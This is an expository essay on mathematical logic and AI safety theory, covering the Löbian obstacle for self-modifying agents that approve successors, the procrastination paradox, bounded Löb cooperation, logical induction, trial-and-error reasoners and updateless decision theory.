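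Artemov claims that selector proofs undercut the Lucas–Penrose argument, because a machine can verify its own consistency in the serial sense. He also thinks they remove a supposed barrier to artificial intelligence that checks itself. But Lucas could repeat the argument with the consistency of PA + Con(PA). People who trust PA accept that this theory is consistent, and PA has no selector proof of it. Putnam's reply works against both versions, however we define consistency.

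Turing took a different view of what these theorems mean for machines, saying in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought that several theorems came close to showing this, but that they set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. No program can correctly settle every mathematical question, so one that never makes a mistake must leave some questions unanswered. Turing asked for "fair play" for machines, since human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques.

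A machine that is allowed to be wrong can conclude that it is probably consistent, because its axioms seem true and nobody has found a contradiction in them, and it can revise that conclusion if somebody finds one. Most mathematicians who believe that set theory is consistent have no better grounds for their belief.

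## Can an agent approve a successor whose consistency it cannot prove?

Turing's fallible machine can revise its own reasoning later. A program that hands control to a new version of itself may not get that chance, so its designers might want it to hand over control only if it can prove that the new version is safe.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether a program could find such a proof. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies the safety of advanced AI. A tiling agent approves successors that reason by its own standards, and those successors approve further ones, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

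### Where the proof gets stuck

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal is to keep the water below the top. Let Safe(x) mean that the water will stay below the top if the program in charge does x. The program does x only if it has proved Safe(x) in some theory T, such as PA plus a description of the dam.

Engineers now offer the program a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before installing it, the program has to prove that the successor's decisions will be safe. The natural argument is short:

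1. The successor does x only if it has found a proof of Safe(x) in T.
2. If T proves Safe(x), then Safe(x).
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The program can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. It would not need line 2 if it predicted everything the successor would do, but then there would be little point in having a smarter successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to approve its successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

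So the program needs line 2 for every x at once. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. Let P be the statement that every available action is safe. If T proves P, it also proves Safe(x) for each x, and line 2 then implies that each x is safe. So if T proved line 2, it would also prove "if T proves P, then P", and therefore P. The program can use line 2 only if T already proves that every action is safe, including shutting all the gates in a flood.

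This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even though the program has no particular reason to doubt its successor, which has exactly the same standards. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, gives a more detailed model in which leaving its code alone is one of the actions an agent may choose. In this model, an agent that has to prove its future decisions safe cannot approve even leaving its code alone.

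The agent has a default policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. It takes an action the component suggests only after checking a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this design never does worse than the default. But the agent cannot make the same argument in T about a successor with the same design.

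Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. They also find a stranger problem, which arises because the machine has to compare the new version with its present self and cannot rule out that its present theory is inconsistent. By explosion, a machine with an inconsistent theory might approve anything, including the best possible policy, so the machine cannot prove that any change would be better than staying as it is.

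Switching to a paraconsistent logic would not remove the obstacle by itself. Löb's proof, like Curry's paradox, never uses negation, so it does not depend on explosion.

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But the seventh successor uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor of its own.

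An agent that starts at an infinite level, above all the numbered theories, delays the end of its line of successors but can't prevent it. It must choose a successor at some numbered level, perhaps the millionth, which leaves a million rewrites. Starting at a higher ordinal doesn't help, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, as in Gentzen's proof.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. If T₀ is PA, an agent that uses T₁ can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor, which has only PA, cannot. The agent can do so because PA proves that each case of the theorem is provable in PA, and T₁ adds that whatever PA proves is true.

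### Attempts to avoid running out

Some attempts to fix this allow too many actions. Suppose the program may do x if x is "acceptable", meaning that either x is safe or T proves that x is acceptable. A chain of such proofs should eventually lead back to a proof of safety. But by definition, x is acceptable if T proves that it is, so Löb's theorem makes every action acceptable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried reversing the sequence of theories, so that T₀ has the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axiom about T₂, and so on for ever. No theory has such an axiom about itself. In this simple form, however, T₀ can prove that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index by one. Whatever T₀ proves, T₁ therefore proves too, and by T₀'s axiom whatever T₁ proves is true. T₀ can thus prove that everything it proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it then proves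 every statement.

They repaired this by adding a condition to each axiom. The axiom of Tₙ now lets it rely on the next theory's proofs only if the number n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If the theories are extensions of PA, each can prove its own condition by calculation and so use its axiom. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every number, so it can no longer justify raising all the indices.

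The drawback is that T₀ proves ZF is inconsistent, because the old argument derives a contradiction in T₀ from the assumption that ZF is consistent. If ZF is in fact consistent, this theorem is false. T₀ itself remains consistent, but the false theorem could matter in practice. Suppose a program has to open a gate at some point, and it considers a plan to search for a contradiction in ZF and open the gate when it finds one. T₀ would prove that this plan works, even though the gate would never open if ZF is consistent.

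Another of their constructions, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory with an extra symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The new axiom is that if k is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with k − 1 in place of k.

We can show by induction that the theory is consistent. When k is 0, the new axiom is trivially true because it makes no claim. Now suppose that all the theory's axioms are true when k is n. Then everything the theory proves is also true when k is n, so the new axiom is true when k is n + 1. The axioms are therefore true for every natural number k.

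An agent that uses this theory takes an action when it has proved the action safe for the next k steps. Its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, provided that k is greater than 0. Both agents use the same theory, so neither loses mathematical ability. But the agents cannot prove that k is greater than 0, and the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps. It is also hard to say what an agent would believe about k.

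Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves that the next one's theorems are true, provided they have the form "for every time t, such-and-such holds up to t" and a program can check the claim for any particular t. "For every time t, the water stays below the top of the dam up to t" is an example, if a program can calculate what happens at the dam. Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent could use these theories to approve an unlimited number of rewrites, including when it is trying to maximize a total of rewards that count for less the later they arrive.

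### Putting a task off for ever

Fallenstein and Soares also show what can happen if an agent trusts its successors too freely. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it runs the same code at the next step and faces the same choice.

The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. It trusts its own proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case and that it can safely do nothing. The next version reasons in the same way, and so does every version after that, so no version ever presses the button.

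This is called the procrastination paradox. Waiting would be reasonable if there were a deadline. If the agent had to press the button by step 10, the version at step 10 would have no later version to rely on, so it would press the button, and the earlier versions would have been right to expect that. Without a deadline, each version relies on the next and none has to act.

An agent that uses ZFC and presses the button by default avoids this paradox. It cannot prove that its next version's proofs are reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the paradox, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

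Fallenstein's sound theories seem to pass this test, because "somebody presses the button at some time" does not have the required form. No check up to a particular time can refute the claim, since somebody might still press the button later. The drawback is that an agent cannot use these theories to justify trusting a successor's proofs about goals of this kind.

A contradiction about an endless sequence of agents matters even though real buttons do not last for ever, because PA and ZFC can describe such sequences whether or not any exist. If a rule for trusting successors leads to such a contradiction, then in classical logic it also proves every statement about a real dam.

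### The thesis advisors

Researchers on this problem tell a parable about a world whose history has no beginning. A young mathematician mentions a surprising theorem, and a colleague asks her for the proof. She says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor and has carefully established that her advisor uses exactly the same standards of proof as she does. The advisor had heard it from her own advisor and made the same check, and so on back forever. Each claims to have proved the theorem by proving that a reliable person had proved it, but nobody has ever derived it from the axioms.

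Nik Weaver proposed one way to prevent this. An agent may act if PA proves that the action is safe, if PA proves that PA proves it, and so on for any finite number of layers. The agent can then use a theorem that another program displays if that program also displays the number of layers. If one program accepts a theorem with 1,584 layers, the next can pass it on with 1,585. Following the numbers down leads to a program that did the original work.

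Weaver's agents all use PA instead of a descending sequence of theories, but they have to know the number of layers. If a successor says only that some number of layers exists, the agent cannot turn this into a proof with a definite number, and it still cannot approve a successor that is free to use any number.

People seem to partly avoid the problem and partly ignore it. Real chains of advisors have a beginning, and someone who doubts a theorem can ask to see the proof. People can also become less confident as a chain gets longer, just as the author in the preface paradox should be less confident that a longer book is free of errors.

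But mathematicians also assume that whatever they prove is true, and PA cannot prove this about itself. They usually avoid trouble because nobody has written down a theory that contains all their reasoning, including that assumption, so we have no such theory to apply Löb's theorem to. But we can apply it to an AI agent with a known theory in its code. The assumption can still mislead people, too. Someone who puts off a tax return every evening, confident they will do it tomorrow, is making the button agent's mistake.

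### Agents that can read only short proofs

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that a version of Löb's theorem applies to real machines, even though none can search through proofs of every length.

Let p(k) be a statement about a whole number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose a theory such as PA proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)". Critch's theorem is that the theory then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

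How fast the limit f(k) has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the theory describes it in code. Critch expects this expansion to be roughly proportional in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of the number of digits in k.

So an agent cannot escape Löb's theorem with one general argument for trusting proofs that covers every length limit. But for a particular limit, the method behind Pudlák's short consistency proofs lets PA show that every line of a proof below that length is true. An agent could therefore approve a successor that never uses a proof of more than a million characters. The proof it needs for this gets longer as the limit rises, so the agent's resources restrict how capable a successor it can approve.

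Critch mainly uses the theorem to show how programs could cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the reasoning seems circular, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch put the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first either expected defection or gave a bad argument for cooperation.

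The two copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate when their limit is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each copy finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for every k from the code. Critch's theorem then implies that PA proves p(k) for every sufficiently large k.

If FairBot's theory is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because the theory cannot prove that the defector will cooperate. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs that follow a similar rule. An earlier program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so it would defect if somebody added a comment to the opponent's code.

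The button agent and FairBot both respond to proofs about what other programs will do, but with opposite effects. When the button agent finds a proof that the button will get pressed, it leaves the button alone. FairBot's circular reasoning is safe because its code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof that both copies will cooperate, which helps make the conclusion true.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes another model of what an agent believes, as a complement to Critch's work. The model is meant to avoid the obstacle, but the paper leaves open whether agents built on it would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

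### Systems that people trust

People also have to decide whether to rely on a machine's reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which they revised in May 2026, prove a result about this case. They use these definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
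- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, a system A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question each time. A program G calls A to determine whether G itself will eventually stop. G then runs forever if A answers that it will stop, and stops if A gives any other answer.

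If A output that G stops, that output would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it does not output this, and G therefore stops. People who assume that A is accurate can prove this, but A cannot output it. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to systems that use chance or may never finish, and to planning and finding routes through a network.

The requirement that A is never wrong can also be relaxed. Suppose that A gives probabilities, and that each one it gives is within 0.25 of the true value. If A always finishes, it must abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99. In another version, there is a short proof that some program does not stop within a given number of steps, but A needs almost that many steps to find this out.

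Much depends on what trust means. Without any assumption about A, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then G stops. A may be able to prove this too, and could report it if conditional answers were allowed. Putnam made the same reply to Lucas. People who trust A also assume that it is accurate, which lets them conclude that G stops. An agent that uses T₁ can similarly assume that whatever T₀ proves is true.

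Panigrahy and Sharan say that the assumption can come from a proof, from testing, or from both. But a million correct answers make A's accuracy likely without proving it. If trusting A means having only the confidence that those answers support, people have strong evidence that G stops, but not a provably correct solution. In that case, the definition of human-level reasoning does not require A to solve the problem.

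The same trap works on a person. Suppose a program will read Dr Jones's signed answer at midnight, run forever if she has written that it will stop, and stop otherwise. Colleagues who assume she never signs a false statement can prove that the program will stop, but she cannot truthfully sign that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. They also accept that A might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A new system could answer the question about G correctly, but someone could write another program to trap that system.

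### Does the obstacle belong to the model?

A sceptic could reply that real agents need not act on proofs. When engineers replace the software at a dam, they test the new version, watch how it behaves and keep the old one in case something goes wrong, without proving that every theorem of the new version's theory is true. A program could approve its successor in the same way, and Löb's theorem would not prevent it.

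Fallenstein and Soares admit that it is unrealistic for an agent to use formal logic to reason about its environment. They defend the model on the grounds that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system will probably use it when it needs to be very confident about its next version. That is plausible for some properties, such as whether a program ever exceeds its memory, but much less so for a claim like "the water stays below the top", which also depends on the rain.

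According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with research on tiling agents, suggested assuming a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Such a system would not have to approve a new learning algorithm. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of the 2013 paper, a supporter of the research wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on the problem brings anyone closer to building a safe AI.

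The sceptics seem right about the obstacle. An agent is unable to approve a successor just like itself only if it demands a proof and must find that proof in the theory the successor uses. The procrastination paradox is harder to dismiss, because the button agent's argument depends only on enough trust in the next version. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox reappears in almost the same form in a system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. Testing would not reveal the mistake quickly, since an agent that will never press the button behaves just like one that is about to, until the second agent presses it.

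## Can an agent reason well without settling whether its axioms are consistent?

An agent might avoid the Löbian obstacle by relying less on its theory. It could treat its axioms as provisional and withdraw them when they cause trouble, or it could assign probabilities to mathematical statements and update them as proofs come in.

### Axioms on trial

In the mid-1970s, the logicians Robert Jeroslow and Roberto Magari each proposed a model of mathematics by trial and error. Jeroslow called his models experimental logics in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂ theories* (1975). An experimental logic is a rule that a program can follow to determine which statements a reasoner accepts at each moment. In *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977), Hájek calls a statement recurring if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many moments, and stable if the reasoner accepts it at all but finitely many moments.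 The logic is convergent if every recurring statement is stable, so the reasoner never alternates forever between accepting and rejecting a statement. A theorem of a convergent logic is a statement that the reasoner eventually accepts and never gives up again.

Magari's dialectical systems follow a more definite procedure. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, describe a version that works roughly like this:

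1. Put the possible axioms in a fixed order.
2. At each stage, derive a few more consequences of the axioms accepted so far.
3. If no contradiction has appeared, accept the next axiom on the list.
4. If one has appeared, find the shortest opening stretch of the list that leads to it. Remove the last accepted axiom in that stretch, then propose the later ones again, one at a time.

Let E be the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but when n is 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Suppose the list begins with the rules of calculation, then E, then "not E".

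| What the system does | Axioms accepted afterwards |
|---|---|
| Proposes the rules of calculation | Rules |
| Proposes E | Rules, E |
| Proposes "not E" | Rules, E, not E |
| Notices that E and "not E" conflict | Rules, E |
| Tries n = 40 and finds that E conflicts with the rules | Rules |
| Proposes "not E" again | Rules, not E |

The system had to propose "not E" again because E was its only reason for rejecting "not E". In the terms of *Trial and error mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018), E was a provisional thesis for a while, but "not E" is a final thesis.

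The order of the list affects what the system discards. If E had come first, the system would have kept E and thrown out one of the rules of calculation. The order plays the same role as the ranking of beliefs in AGM, but an AGM believer has to notice every conflict at once, and a dialectical system only has to respond to the contradictions it derives.

Throwing out E also discards the part of it that was true. Some versions of the procedure let the system replace an axiom when it finds a counterexample, so E could become "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n below 40". Andrews and San Mauro give the example of replacing "all prime numbers are odd" with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd".

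However, a system might keep replacing an axiom forever. For example, it might propose that every prime is below 10, then below 100, then below 1,000, and so on. Amidei and colleagues show that when this happens, nothing after that axiom on the list ever settles, because each replacement sends the system back to that point. No program can determine in advance, for every system, whether it will get stuck like this.

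Andrews and San Mauro proved that systems that can both delete and replace axioms can reach sets of beliefs that no system limited to replacement can. Their proof relies on the two operations leaving the remaining axioms in different orders. Suppose a system has three axioms in a row, and the third is the replacement for the first. Deleting the first leaves the second ahead of the third, while replacing the first moves the third ahead of the second. If the second and third turn out to conflict, the system drops whichever comes later, so its final beliefs depend on which operation it used.

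### What a trial-and-error reasoner can know about itself

Jeroslow proved that these reasoners have a limit much like the one Gödel found. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, states that if an experimental logic is consistent and convergent, and its theorems include those of Peano arithmetic (PA) and everything that follows from them classically, then it does not prove some true statement of the form "every number passes this check".

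We can use Gödel's coding to construct a sentence K that the logic proves equivalent to "from some moment on, the reasoner never accepts K".

- Suppose K is not a theorem. Then there is a moment t after which the reasoner never accepts K. A program can check this for any particular later moment, so "the reasoner never accepts K after t" is a true statement of the right form. If the logic proved it, it would also prove K.
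- Suppose K is a theorem. Then there is a moment t after which the reasoner always accepts K, which is again a true statement of the right form. If the logic proved it, it would also prove "not K", and would be inconsistent.

In either case the logic fails to prove a truth about what its own user will go on accepting.

Suppose a dialectical system proposes the axioms of PA one at a time. PA can prove that the axioms the system finally keeps are consistent. If they led to a contradiction, the proof would use only finitely many of them, and the system would eventually find that proof and remove one of those axioms. If PA is consistent, the system never removes an axiom, so the theory it ends up with is PA itself. Solomon Feferman published a closely related result in 1960.

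This does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA can prove that the system keeps any particular PA axiom, because PA can prove that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, but it does not prove that the system keeps them all. The theorem does not apply because "follows from the axioms that the system finally keeps" fails the third of Gödel's conditions, which requires a theory to prove that whatever is provable is provably provable.

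A trial-and-error reasoner can therefore be sure that its final beliefs will be consistent without knowing what they will be. This is close to the position of Lucas's mathematician, who corrects contradictions after noticing them. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså, 2017) examines what such models contribute to the argument about minds and machines. The models seem to add little to self-knowledge. A nurse who resolves to correct every contradictory patient record knows that the records will eventually be consistent if she lives long enough, but that does not help her decide which drug to give today.

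Final beliefs can also be consistent and wrong. Amidei and colleagues consider systems whose deductions obey classical logic and that eventually propose every statement. If such a system is consistent, it ends up accepting either the statement or its negation in every case. Suppose that it always has PA's axioms available and that the first statement it proposes is "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, adding this false statement to PA's axioms does not lead to a contradiction, so the system keeps the statement forever. Changing the order of proposals would correct this error but could not prevent all such errors. By Jeroslow's theorem, the system does not accept some true statement, so it must accept that statement's negation.

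Until its beliefs settle, the system isn't protected even against contradictions. While it accepts E, it also accepts that the formula gives a prime for n = 40, and by explosion the rules and E together imply every statement. As Andrews and San Mauro point out, one cannot certify at any finite stage that the accepted axioms are consistent. A program running a dam would have to act on provisional theses.

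### A market in mathematical statements

An agent can use probabilities to act before a question is settled. But under the usual laws of probability, it must give every logical consequence of its premises at least the probability of the premises taken together. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and obeys these laws exactly can't be unsure whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, even if it hasn't done the calculation.

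*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that can be unsure whether its axioms are consistent. Its probabilities are pictured as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Each day a theorem prover working from some theory T publishes a few more theorems, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares.

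Some of the statements a trader has bet on may still be open, so we value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to statements that fits the published theorems and the ordinary meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the largest possible value of its trades grows without limit over time while its largest possible loss stays below some fixed amount. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

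For example, let the statement for day n be that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. Computing the digit would take far too long for an efficient trader, but about one digit in ten seems to be a 7. If the price kept returning to 30 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell a share, wait until the theorem prover settled the statement, and sell another, making about 20 cents per sale on average. So unless an efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

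Garrabrant and colleagues protect the inductor only against bookmakers with limited time. This weakens the older requirement that nobody can offer us a set of bets that we would accept and be certain to lose money on. Demski and colleagues observe that the bookmaker in the usual argument knows every logical consequence of our beliefs, and anyone can lose money to a bookmaker who knows more than they do.

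They also gave an algorithm for computing suitable prices. On day n, it combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders into one, limiting how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. If the combined trader would buy a share, the algorithm raises the share's price until the trader stops buying or the price is almost a dollar. If the trader would sell, the algorithm lowers the price in the same way. Because the definition requires trades to change smoothly with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

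### Betting on consistency

Suppose T is consistent and includes enough arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof from T's axioms with at most f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases. If f(n) is a tower of n twos, the inductor becomes confident that there is no contradiction even among proofs too long for anyone to write down.

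A trader can enforce this by buying one share whenever the price is below 99 cents and waiting for it to pay out. T eventually proves each of these statements by a finite check, so every purchase earns at least a cent. If the price fell below 99 cents infinitely often, the trader would make unlimited profits while risking at most a dollar at a time. Pudlák's method gives short proofs of bounded consistency, but their length still grows with the bound. The inductor needs no proof because it generalises from the cases the theorem prover has already settled.

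Con(T), which covers proofs of every length, is never settled if T proves neither it nor its negation, so a trader who buys it for 90 cents can never show a profit. Yet the price cannot fall to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would spend less than a dollar in total, but if Con(T) were true the shares would be worth an unlimited amount. Nothing published would ever rule that out, so the trader would exploit the market. By the same argument for "not Con(T)", the price of Con(T) cannot rise to a dollar. The inductor's probability for Con(T) therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, though these theorems do not determine which value.

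The inductor can do better with theories that are inconsistent. Suppose an efficient program produces an endless list of inconsistent theories, one a day. The inductor's probability that the theory for day n is consistent approaches 0 as n increases, even if finding a contradiction in each theory would take much longer than a day. These theorems are less help to somebody with only one doubtful theory, because they all describe what happens in the long run. Demski and colleagues write that an inductor's early beliefs can be "almost anything".

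### If the theorem prover contradicts itself

Garrabrant and colleagues assume that T, the theory that supplies the inductor with theorems, is consistent. If it isn't, the theorem prover will eventually publish both a statement and its negation. From then on, no assignment of true or false to statements fits everything published, so a trader's holdings have no possible values. Only the finitely many values from earlier days count towards exploitation, so they cannot grow without limit.

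If an inductor relies on an inconsistent theory, no trader exploits the market, whatever the prices are. An algorithm that gave every statement a probability of 0.5, or that believed only statements with an even number of symbols, would meet the criterion. This is very similar to explosion, since the inductor may believe anything and still meet the criterion.

Until the contradiction appears, the inductor sets the same prices it would if the same theorems had come from a consistent source. That may be reassuring in practice, but the criterion guarantees nothing about any finite number of days.

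A more cautious design would feed theorems of PA to the inductor and let it bet on what stronger theories prove. If ZFC, the standard set theory, turned out to be inconsistent, the price of "ZFC is consistent" would fall to zero, and the guarantees about the other prices would still hold. We might also let the theorem prover withdraw axioms, as a dialectical system does. But Garrabrant and colleagues' definition only lets the prover add theorems, so their results would not automatically carry over.

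### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor can trust its future self in a way that an agent using PA cannot. Suppose that on day n we ask the inductor how likely a statement is, given that on day 2ⁿ it will assign that statement a probability above 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its answer will be at least about 0.9, with an error that shrinks as n increases. It can give this answer without predicting what it will learn in the meantime.

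Löb's theorem does not make this a paradox, because the trust is only approximate. Traders might bet on the sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents." They would buy it if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the sentence would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above. The price therefore approaches 50 cents, where a trader would need to know it very precisely to profit.

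Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues had used a similar idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Tarski had shown that a consistent classical theory cannot define truth for its own language. Christiano and his colleagues asked whether a reasoner could instead have a symbol for its own probabilities. They proposed that if the reasoner's probability for a statement lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does.

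Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 0.5."

1. If the probability of G were less than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain of this. It would then be certain of G, so the probability would be 1.
2. If the probability were more than 0.5, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so the probability would be 0.
3. So the probability of G is exactly 0.5.

The reasoner is certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives only even odds that the probability is below 0.5. It can know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

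Christiano and colleagues proved that for any consistent theory there are probabilities that obey this principle and the laws of probability and that give the theory's axioms probability 1, but they gave no algorithm for finding them. If the theory is inconsistent, no such probabilities exist, because the laws of probability do not allow a statement and its negation to both have probability 1. This approach also does not remove the procrastination paradox.

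### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

None of these results specifies what an agent should do. Demski and colleagues connect probability with action and give conditions under which an agent would not choose to modify itself. They study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

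Suppose a being that can perfectly predict an agent's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. An ordinary agent might want to rewrite its code before the toss to make sure it would pay. An updateless agent doesn't need to, because it would pay anyway.

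Demski and colleagues prove their simplest result about UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory that chooses a response to every possible observation in one calculation. They assume the world is fair, meaning an agent's prospects depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. The two plans are equally good because the world is fair, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

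This agent never has to trust a later self, because it has already worked out what it will do in every case. The result therefore does not satisfy the Vingean principle, which rules out relying on such predictions. UDT 1.0, an earlier version, chooses one action at a time and so leaves later choices open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and remembers the rules but not its earlier choice. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now.

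One theorem in the paper simply assumes these problems away, which Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable". A better one shows that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action if five conditions hold:

- Each self-modification changes the response to only one observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Changing a response by rewriting the code is worth the same as already having that response.
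- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.
- The agent expects to do at least as well when it knows only that it will make the best choice as when it knows what that choice is.

Demski and colleagues admit that the last condition is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

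Neither coherence nor logical omniscience appears on this list, but the paper's framework builds in coherence by giving the agent an ordinary probability distribution. The proof also depends on coherence. Its last steps replace one description of the agent's action with another that the agent is certain is equivalent, on the assumption that the expected value stays the same. This holds for coherent probabilities, but an agent with incoherent ones might value the same action differently under two descriptions.

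Coherence in this strict sense requires a good deal of logical omniscience. An agent that is certain of some axioms must also be certain of everything that follows from them, and the axioms must be consistent. Unlike the agents facing the Löbian obstacle, this agent does not have to prove its own consistency, but the theorem assumes it.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the ideal probabilities with a logical inductor's, and describe two difficulties. First, an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor may be nonsense. Second, the agent needs probabilities for statements about its own complete state of belief. At any time, an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any statement the inductor has assigned one to, so it would have no probability itself. Sam Eisenstat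 has proposed a way to extend the probabilities to such long statements. It is still a conjecture that the tiling results hold when a logical inductor's probabilities replace the ideal ones.

### Is logic the core of an agent or one of its tools?

Some people conclude from the Löbian obstacle that an agent's basic decisions should not depend on formal logic at all. A program running a dam could learn from experience when to consult a theorem prover, as an engineer learns when to consult a table of figures. If the prover started giving absurd answers, the program would stop using it.

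Other researchers think this only moves the problem. The part of the program that decides whether to trust the prover also relies on assumptions, even if nobody has written them down. If it acts on whatever the prover proves in T, it behaves as if T's theorems are true, and T cannot prove that they all are. The program as a whole then relies on more than T, and we can ask whether it would trust a successor that relies on the same assumptions. These researchers ask why a good agent's basic decisions could not follow rules of logic that the agent would also endorse.

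Whether an agent can trust its successor depends largely on what "trust" means. If it means accepting the successor's proofs, an agent can trust itself without difficulty. But the engineers at the dam need a program that will hand over control of the gates when it should, and Löb's theorem limits what a program can prove about that decision.

The case for logic as a tool seems stronger for agents that learn. Löb's theorem applies to a theory that contains all the classical consequences of its axioms, and a learned habit of relying on a prover need not be one. The habit can have exceptions, and it can weaken after a mistake. However, the agent's designers would find it harder to prove anything about how it will behave, which was the original reason for using logic.

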